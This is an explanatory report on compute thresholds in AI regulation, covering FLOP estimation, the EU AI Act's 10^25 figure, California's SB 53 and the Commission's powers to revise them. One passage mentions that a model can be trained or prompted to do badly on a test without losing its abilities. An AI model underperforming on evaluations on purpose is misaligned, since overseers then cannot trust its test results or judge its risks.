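# How compute thresholds in AI law are revised, and whether to raise, lower or freeze them

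## What is a compute threshold, and why does it go out of date?

A compute threshold is a figure, written into a law, for the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. A developer whose model exceeds the figure takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets the figure at 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets it at 10^26, ten times higher. A US executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26, until the next administration withdrew the order in January 2025.

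Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100 running at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers reach that total in months by running thousands of chips at once.

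Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, in both pretraining and post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, describes both phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers tune the pretrained model to follow instructions and improve particular skills, such as coding and reasoning.

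For a long time, pretraining accounted for nearly all the compute used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3.1 model on example answers, one of its main post-training steps, took about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. The study, which was written for the European Commission's science service but whose conclusions are the authors' own, estimates that post-training made up about 20% of the total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning.

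Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time it is run. Some recent models use a great deal of it because they work through a problem at length before they answer. Erben and colleagues don't count customers' use of a model toward the threshold, but they do count inference that is part of training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on the result took about 10^11, so a count without the search would miss more than 99% of the compute.

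### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone can estimate an ordinary language model's training compute on paper from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens in the training run.

For every token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward from the error to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much, or four operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

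training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching Meta's published figure. The shortcut leaves out some of the computation used to relate the words in a passage to one another, which increases with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

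On either figure, Llama used around four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. By the simple formula, it passed 10^25 after roughly 4 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26. Model size matters as much as the quantity of text. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama, but its total is only 1.7 × 10^24, about a sixth of the EU threshold.

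Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. Both papers count only the active parameters, so a very large model can still have a modest FLOP count.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the training time and the share of that top speed the chips actually achieve. Erben and colleagues say this share is usually 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40%, an assumed figure from the middle of the range, the chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That falls within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for a large run.

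Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size hardly matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But it could determine whether a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 crosses a threshold, and there is no standard method for settling such a case.

Sources also do not fully agree on which operations to count. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, an early and detailed defence of the approach, recommended counting only pretraining, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and recounting each time would be burdensome. A year later, in the study for the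 Commission's science service, Heim and three co-authors recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, especially what harm it could do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and some precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, are needed during training. Training compute is known earlier, because a company about to use thousands of chips for three months has to calculate it to budget for the run.

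In principle, outsiders can also check the number. Companies that rent out computing power keep records for billing and performance, and outsiders can use them to estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model's design or data. But the EU would have trouble getting these records. Erben and colleagues note that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe and that the Commission's legal authority to demand such records is unclear.

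A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a compute threshold also separates developers by how much they can spend. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, which is more than most university groups can afford but within reach of a well-funded start-up.

The link between compute and capability is the loosest of these reasons, but also the most important. The same study reproduces data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly go with better prediction of the next token. Average scores on collections of tests also tend to rise with compute, though the trend is weaker. Compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. The researcher Sara Hooker has objected that small models now often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues largely concede the point and reply that the EU has another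 way to cover a small but dangerous model.

One advantage of compute over test scores is that it is harder to manipulate. A developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on a test without reducing its real abilities, but cutting the training compute makes the model worse if the methods and data stay the same.

This is why Heim describes the threshold as a first filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. He compares it to the weight limits that sort road vehicles into classes. A limit of 3.5 tons is a crude measure of how dangerous a vehicle is, but anyone can check it, and more specific rules can follow from it.

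Under the current text of the EU law, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but its provider may argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging to the same class. California defines a "frontier model" as any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, and its definition allows neither kind of exception. The law's second test, annual revenue above $500 million, decides only which developers bear the heavier duties. A badly placed threshold therefore does more damage in California than in the EU, where officials have some ways to work around it.

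### Two ways a fixed number drifts

The numbers stay where lawmakers put them while training practice changes, and it changes in two ways that matter.

As developers spent more, the training compute of notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Erben and colleagues cite. At that pace, training compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about a year and a half. When Heim published his paper in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26. As budgets grow, a threshold that once covered only a handful of leading companies starts to cover the companies behind them. Old models also stay above the threshold, however ordinary their abilities come to look. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it will always be above a threshold of 10^25. If the aim is to keep attention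 on the most advanced models, this is a reason to raise the threshold.

Algorithmic efficiency also improves, meaning that better data, designs and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If that requirement halves, a new model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could match an older one that took 1.8 × 10^25, yet fall just under the EU threshold while the older one is above it. Post-training techniques can improve performance further. Heim estimated their gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, often for very little extra computation. He doubted that they could make up for several generations of growth in scale, and advised lawmakers to set the threshold with a safety margin. If the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of ability, these improvements are a reason to lower the threshold.

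The two trends affect different models, so they don't cancel out. Raising the threshold to exclude models that are no longer among the most advanced also lets more of the new, efficient models fall below it. Lowering it to catch those efficient models also brings in many older ones that never benefited from the new methods; Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator might then need an extra rule based on the date of development. Neither trend has replaced the other, since developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build still larger models.

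Whether a threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants early notice of what the newest models can do will raise it as the largest training runs grow. One who wants to keep a fixed level of capability under supervision will lower it as training becomes more efficient. Heim treats the rate of efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may learn to cope with a given level of capability and may improve its defences.

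EU law requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but does not say whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them. More efficient hardware mainly makes large runs affordable to more developers, which is, if anything, a reason to raise them. Heim considers the mention of hardware misplaced, since a cheaper chip does not change what 10^25 operations can produce.

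### The three numbers and who controls them

The laws also differ in who can change the threshold. The Commission can amend the EU figure itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California a change needs new legislation, although the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, points to a yearly assessment by the state's Department of Technology. The former federal figure was the easiest to alter. *EO 14110*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and set 10^26 as the figure until the Secretary had defined them.

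That order ended on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A new order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". Officials will pick those models through classified benchmark tests, according to Defense One (2026).

| Law | Number | What it triggers | Who can change it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, with duties of notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | The Commission, by delegated act | AI Act Service Desk; Erben and colleagues |
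| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency reports and incident reporting; for developers with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The Legislature, by statute; the Department of Technology advises | California Legislature; Latham & Watkins |
| US Executive Order 14110 (ended January 2025) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | The Secretary of Commerce, while the order was in force | Code of Federal Regulations |

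## How can the European Commission change the 10^25 figure?

The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which nobody outside the Commission has to vote for. The change would probably take about five months from a finished draft, or three if the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) both agreed early not to object. The Commission can also leave the figure at 10^25 and change which models count as above it, by ruling on individual models or by revising its advice on how to count operations.

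The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these powers. The consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk marks amended passages, and it has no marks on Article 51, which contains the threshold, or Article 52, which contains the procedure for individual models. The reform changed Article 97, which governs delegated acts, only by adding two other powers to those it covers. Euronews (2025) reported that the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained that the Commission's proposal for the reform did not raise the threshold.

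### A duty without a deadline

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". In EU legislation, "shall" normally creates an obligation. The wording is weaker for Annex XIII, a list of criteria for judging individual models, which the Commission "is empowered" to amend, according to its *Article 52* page.

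The law's preamble also describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time", according to the text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. Courts use recitals, the paragraphs of a preamble, to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

The Commission describes the provision more loosely than the law, which uses the word "shall". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the Commission "may update the threshold" so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), its main interpretation of the rules for these models, uses "empowered" instead of "shall".

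The most natural reading is that the Commission must act once the number no longer reflects the state of the art, but that the Commission judges whether this has happened. EU courts usually overturn complex technical assessments only for a manifest error. Anyone arguing that the Commission is late would also have to show whether the number should have been raised or lowered, and Article 51 does not settle that.

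Parliament, the Council or any member state could still take the Commission to court under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which covers an EU institution's unlawful failure to act. The complainant first calls on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to bring the case. A reasoned refusal generally counts as a position, so the complainant would have to challenge the refusal instead.

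Sweden won a case of this kind in December 2015. EU rules on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first needed an impact assessment. In *Sweden v Commission* the General Court rejected that argument. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, nearly four years late. A case about the compute threshold would be harder to win because Article 51(3) sets no deadline, and a win might not produce a new number quickly.

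A company would find it harder still. Under Article 265, private parties can essentially complain only that an institution failed to address an act to them, whereas a new threshold would apply to every provider. A company could more realistically argue that its own model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and challenge the decision if the Commission disagrees.

### From draft to law

The European Commission's *Article 97* page lists the steps for adopting a delegated act. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts named by each member state, who advise but do not vote. Under Recital 111, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, should also consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold. The Commission also usually publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment.

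The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either one blocks the act. If both tell the Commission that they will not object, the act can enter into force before the period ends.

Under Article 290 TFEU, Parliament can block a delegated act only if a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, votes to object, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority to block one. Neither can amend the text, so if Parliament accepted that the threshold should rise but preferred 5 × 10^25 to a proposed 10^26, it would have to reject the whole act and hope the Commission proposed a better one.

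The AI Act fixes only the objection period. The other durations in this estimate are optimistic assumptions for a draft that changes one number and has already been written:

| Step | Both institutions waive the wait | Ordinary case | One institution asks for more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation and public comment | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Revision, translation and adoption | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
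| Objection period | About 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | About 3 months | About 5 months | About 8 months |

Holidays can lengthen the process, because the institutions have agreed that the Commission will not normally submit delegated acts during the Christmas and summer breaks. The act might also set a later start date to give providers time to prepare.

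Five months is short enough to keep up with growth in training compute. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2024, the training compute of notable models would not quite double in that time, and the thresholds under discussion differ by a factor of ten. Deciding to begin takes longer. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

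The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, so by about the start of May 2029.

The European Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, while leaving its other powers under the Act in place. Revocation does not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the number to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the power, the number would stay at 10^26 until the EU passed a new law. Because revocation would freeze the number, it is a poor remedy if Parliament or the Council thinks the Commission has been too slow to change it.

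### How far the power reaches

The Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it, because Article 51(3) lets it "amend" the figure and sets no minimum or maximum. But the new number has to serve the purpose of the class, which is to identify models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission cannot rewrite that definition, because Article 3 is not among the provisions it can change by delegated act. Nor can it rewrite the duties that Article 55 attaches to the class.

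In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "the most advanced models" as the best models at any given time, not the best models of 2024. It expects the level that counts as most advanced to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and expressly rejects a fixed level.

This makes raising the threshold easier to justify than lowering it. If better methods let a developer reproduce a leading 2024 model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, that would not be a reason under the guidelines to lower the threshold, because the leading models are now more capable. The Commission would need evidence that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP match today's leading models. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous ability might also reasonably object that it stays dangerous after the best models have surpassed it.

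Article 290 TFEU would also be an obstacle to very large cuts, because it allows the Commission to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law. In *Parliament v Council*, a 2012 case about guarding the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that only the legislature can adopt provisions that require political choices. Cutting the threshold to 10^23 looks like such a choice, because it would put almost every general-purpose model under the strictest duties and so erase the legislature's distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models. A cut to 5 × 10^24 looks much more like an update.

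It is less clear whether the Commission could replace compute with another measure. One argument that it could rests on Recital 111, which treats compute as only one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, based on what was known when the law entered into force. On this view, the essential element is the class of highly capable models, and counting FLOP is just a way to identify them, which the Commission should be free to replace when a better one becomes available.

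The power is worded too narrowly to support that argument. The Commission may "amend the thresholds" and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". Deleting the compute presumption would go beyond amending its threshold, and the Commission can add benchmarks without deleting anything. The Court of Justice has interpreted these verbs strictly, holding in *Parliament v Commission* (2016) that a power to supplement a law lets the Commission add detail but not change the law's text.

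The Commission can probably add a capability test alongside the compute threshold but cannot abolish the threshold, though no court has ruled on this. Raising the threshold to 10^30 would have much the same effect as abolishing it, so a court might doubt that a figure no model comes near "reflects the state of the art".

The European Commission also has options between changing the number and adopting a new measure. In its 2024 questions and answers, it raised the possibility of additional thresholds. Under Recital 111, these could take into account how a provider will release a model or how many people may use it. For example, the Commission might presume that every model above 10^26 belongs in the class, and presume the same of models between 10^25 and 10^26 only if they have many business customers.

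#### The missing number in paragraph 1

Article 51(3) refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number. It places a model in the systemic-risk class if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission has designated it. The 10^25 figure is in paragraph 2.

The phrase may just be careless drafting, or "threshold" may also mean the level of capability that paragraph 1 requires. In that case, a delegated act could define that level, for instance as a score on a set of tests. The phrase is repeated in the guidelines without explanation. The ambiguity matters little in practice, because the Commission can supplement benchmarks and indicators in any case and, according to the guidelines, delegated acts will specify the tools for measuring high-impact capabilities.

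The lack of such an act matters because the Commission would have to find some models in the class on its own. On a literal reading of paragraph 1, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best in the world would belong to the class. According to the guidelines, however, its provider would not currently have to notify the Commission, because providers must do so only if their model passes the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the class.

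### Models that have already crossed the line

Article 51 has no transitional rule for a change in the threshold. If the threshold rose to 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would lose the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. This would not legally establish that the model lacks them, since the presumption is only one way of establishing that it has them. But with no test of capabilities in force, the Commission would have little basis for keeping such a model in the systemic-risk class unless it designated the model individually. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, and the simplest solution would be a clause in the delegated act specifying which models leave the list.

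Lowering the threshold would be harder on providers. A provider whose model falls between the new and old thresholds would have two weeks to notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, a provider's duties begin as soon as its model qualifies, so a company could suddenly have to assess the risks of a model it released years earlier. The Commission could avoid this by delaying when the new threshold applies. When the rules began, the legislature similarly gave providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

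If the Commission designates a model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again every six months after that. A provider whose model entered the class by crossing 10^25 has no equivalent right. It can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, and under the guidelines, that argument depends on how the model compares with the most advanced ones at that time. Article 52 has no procedure for showing later that the model has fallen far behind. For these providers, a higher threshold may be the only dependable way to get an ageing model out of the class.

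### Deciding one model at a time

The Commission can designate a model only if it concludes, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used for training, and the model's types of input and output. The Commission may also estimate the compute from a combination of training cost, duration and energy use, which helps if a provider has not disclosed how many operations it used.

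The rest of the annex covers test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. The one fixed number for reach is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Once a provider has made a model available to at least that many, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the EU market. A model less advanced than the leading ones could therefore still enter the class because so many companies rely on it. For models that power AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a European Commission answer on the AI Act Service Desk lists autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive.

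The provider of a designated model takes on the duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. But if the provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the duties date back to when the model qualified, and the Commission can impose a fine.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt the Commission to designate a model by issuing a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the class. The panel must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then designate the model, but does not have to. An alert makes it harder for officials to claim they were unaware of a model, but it gives the Commission no new power, because the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative.

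The Commission could make designation broader or narrower by amending Annex XIII, for example by adding a criterion or specifying how to measure one. This takes a delegated act too, with the same consultation and objection period as a new threshold. Such an amendment seems unlikely soon. An internal note on the Commission's plans for 2026 prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and put the systemic-risk criteria aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on a report by the news service MLex.

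Designating individual models cannot replace a much lower threshold. The Commission has to know that a model exists and what it can do, and then make a reasoned decision for each one. Designation also comes late, because evidence about users or test results mostly appears after release, whereas a provider planning to cross 10^25 has to notify the Commission before training ends.

#### A provider's way out

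When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed or will cross 10^25, it can argue that the model should exceptionally stay out of the class. It can use test results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It can also accept that the model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Safety measures do not support this second argument, because the Commission considers that a risk the provider has reduced still needs managing, so the model stays in the class.

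The provider must produce the evidence, and its arguments must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier task than one whose model was trained with 8 × 10^25. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Before the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider can see the draft decision and the file, and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

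Accepting providers' arguments for an exception under Article 52 is the closest the Commission can come to raising the threshold without a delegated act. If it routinely accepted them for models between 10^25 and 10^26 that trailed the leading models, the threshold would in effect rise for every provider willing to apply. But Article 52 allows this only in exceptional cases. Once most models just above the threshold need an exception, the threshold clearly no longer reflects the state of the art, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it.

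### Changing what counts

The July 2025 guidelines affect the threshold less visibly, through the Commission's rules for counting FLOP. The Commission opened a public consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 and published them on 18 July. Neither Parliament nor the Council had a veto. The Commission can revise the guidelines whenever it thinks this necessary, so it could move some models above or below the threshold by changing how FLOP are counted faster than it could change the figure itself. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

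In general, a provider must count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, not only the parameter updates that Erben and colleagues recommended counting. The biggest difference concerns synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model. If the data are not public, the provider counts the operations used to generate them, including any samples it discarded.

Generating synthetic training data can take a lot of compute. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion active parameters uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. A developer who keeps only one sample in ten would use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to get a trillion usable tokens, which is 80% of the EU threshold before any training on the data.

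The guidelines exclude several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access
- testing the model, including trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- experiments whose only lasting product is what researchers learned from them
- training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning
- training the larger "parent" model used in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a large one

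The last exclusion matters most for the argument about efficient models. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then distils it into a small one using 10^24. The small model's total is 10^24 plus any compute used to generate private training data, so it can easily stay below 10^25 even if it has much of the large model's capability. If the Commission decided to count the large model's training compute, the small model's total would be about ten times the threshold, with no change to Article 51. A decision that large would invite a legal challenge, though the guidelines do say that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

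Under Recital 111, the cumulative compute total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so Commission guidelines that left out any of these would be hard to defend in court.

Providers' estimates also need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Providers must estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins and then keep track of it, because later training by the same provider counts toward the same model. A model can therefore be below 10^25 at release and cross it months later.

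#### The 10^23 criterion

The guidelines have a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose". The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the usual formula.

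The Commission has already raised this lower threshold tenfold, to 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, gives 10^22 as the figure in the consultation draft. The Commission explained that several of the smaller models behind the draft figure were research projects by universities and non-profit groups, and so did not represent the models that the law should cover. The change was easy to make because the 10^23 criterion appears only in the guidelines, whereas the 10^25 figure is in the law.

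The criterion also limits which models can enter the systemic-risk class, since only general-purpose models qualify. A weather model or a chess program could use 10^26 FLOP in training and still fall outside the class. A speech-transcription model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP meets the criterion, but the guidelines don't count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

#### When someone else modifies the model

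Companies often take an existing model and train it further. The guidelines normally treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model.

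The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number would have covered minor changes to large models while leaving out major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third, and says the rule is meant to prepare for the future.

The one-third rule leaves a gap near 10^25. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which would put the model in the systemic-risk class if a single company had done all the training. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it would not normally count as a provider, and the first company's model remains below the threshold. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still hold the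 second company responsible if its training significantly changed what the model can do.

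## Why has the EU figure not been changed so far?

The Commission does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving the figure at 10^25. It reportedly had a plan to update the number in July 2025, and in February 2026 an internal schedule still included a possible change that year. Yet by late November 2026 there was no public sign of a draft delegated act. The most likely explanation is that officials had evidence for both raising and lowering the number and no deadline for deciding, while other work on the AI Act had deadlines.

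### 2025: a plan to update the number

The discussion began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became widely known in January 2025. It claimed to have built its model for a fraction of what its competitors spent, and without access to the same computing power. That spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service that "large numbers of models" had probably already passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* gives his answer at length.

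These developments give reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and Regnier did not choose between them. He said that the threshold should change over time and that capability benchmarks should supplement it, and he pointed out that the AI Office could designate individual models. In principle, the Commission could raise the threshold to exclude less advanced models, then use benchmarks or designation to cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek whatever its training compute.

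Political pressure favoured a higher threshold. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, cited the extra duties on general-purpose models as an example of regulation that holds back innovation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, later promised to "cut red tape" for AI. Pinsent Masons observed that raising the threshold would fit this agenda, while lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved.

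In March 2025 the Commission promised to clarify how it would classify models, using research from its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The guidelines it published on 18 July clarified this but left the 10^25 threshold in place.

Twelve days later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would present its update plan to member states on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold, though not necessarily raising it, and adding a rebuttal mechanism, which would let providers show that the presumption is wrong in their case.

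The AI Act already has such a mechanism, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge noted, but it is meant for exceptional cases. The experts may have wanted an easier route. An easier route would make the exact number matter less, because the provider of an unremarkable model could leave the class without waiting for a new threshold.

#### The September briefing

The Commission planned to give its briefing at a meeting of the European AI Board, where representatives of the member states advise it on the Act. The briefing's contents do not appear to be public, and it is unclear how governments other than France's and Germany's responded.

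Even the minutes of such a meeting might not show whether a particular government had pressed for a higher or lower threshold. In March 2025 the Board agreed that members who want their position in the minutes must say so when they speak, according to the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). The minutes of that meeting record that "several" members wanted longer consultation periods, but do not name them.

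Whatever happened in September, the Commission had plenty of research to draw on. On 14 October 2025 it announced six external studies coordinated by the JRC, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute thresholds. Another proposed a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and a third looked at a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The JRC had worked closely with the AI Office on the project from September 2024 to June 2025, so officials had access to much of this work before the briefing. The Commission expected the findings to inform its policy, but its announcement gave no date for a new threshold and did not indicate whether the number should go up or down.

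#### Left out of the omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. CCIA complained that it "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold", according to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Consumer advocates thought the package already gave the industry too much. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called it deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

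CCIA's members include large American companies, while France and Germany wanted relief for local ones, but all three asked for a higher number. The pressure reported in the press was therefore much more one-sided than the evidence Regnier had described.

### 2026: a tentative date, then enforcement

In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had put the systemic-risk criteria aside in an internal note setting its priorities for the year.

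The law firm Simmons & Simmons summarised the press coverage in more detail. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the priorities included a delegated act, "tentatively scheduled for 2026", that might revise the compute threshold. Most of the other priorities had more specific dates:

| Planned measure | Target date |
|---|---|
| Rules for national regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | First quarter of 2026 |
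| Procedures for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Rules for the AI Office's market surveillance | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Conditions for testing AI systems in the real world | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Possible revision of the compute threshold | 2026, tentatively |

The enforcement procedures had to be ready before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began. The decision on the threshold had no comparable deadline.

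The decision to put the designation criteria aside also made a revision harder. If the Commission raised the threshold without developing the criteria, it would have to rely on the existing, fairly general list in Annex XIII to catch efficient models below the new line. In 2025 Regnier had described an adjusted threshold and better measures of capability as parts of the same solution. The 2026 plan left open a change to the threshold but postponed work on the criteria, which is closely related to measuring capability. Simmons & Simmons took this to mean that the Commission was unlikely to adopt further criteria in 2026, although LexisNexis considered it uncertain whether "de-prioritised" ruled them out for the year.

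In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. This is consistent with the February document, because the entry in that internal work plan was tentative and not binding.

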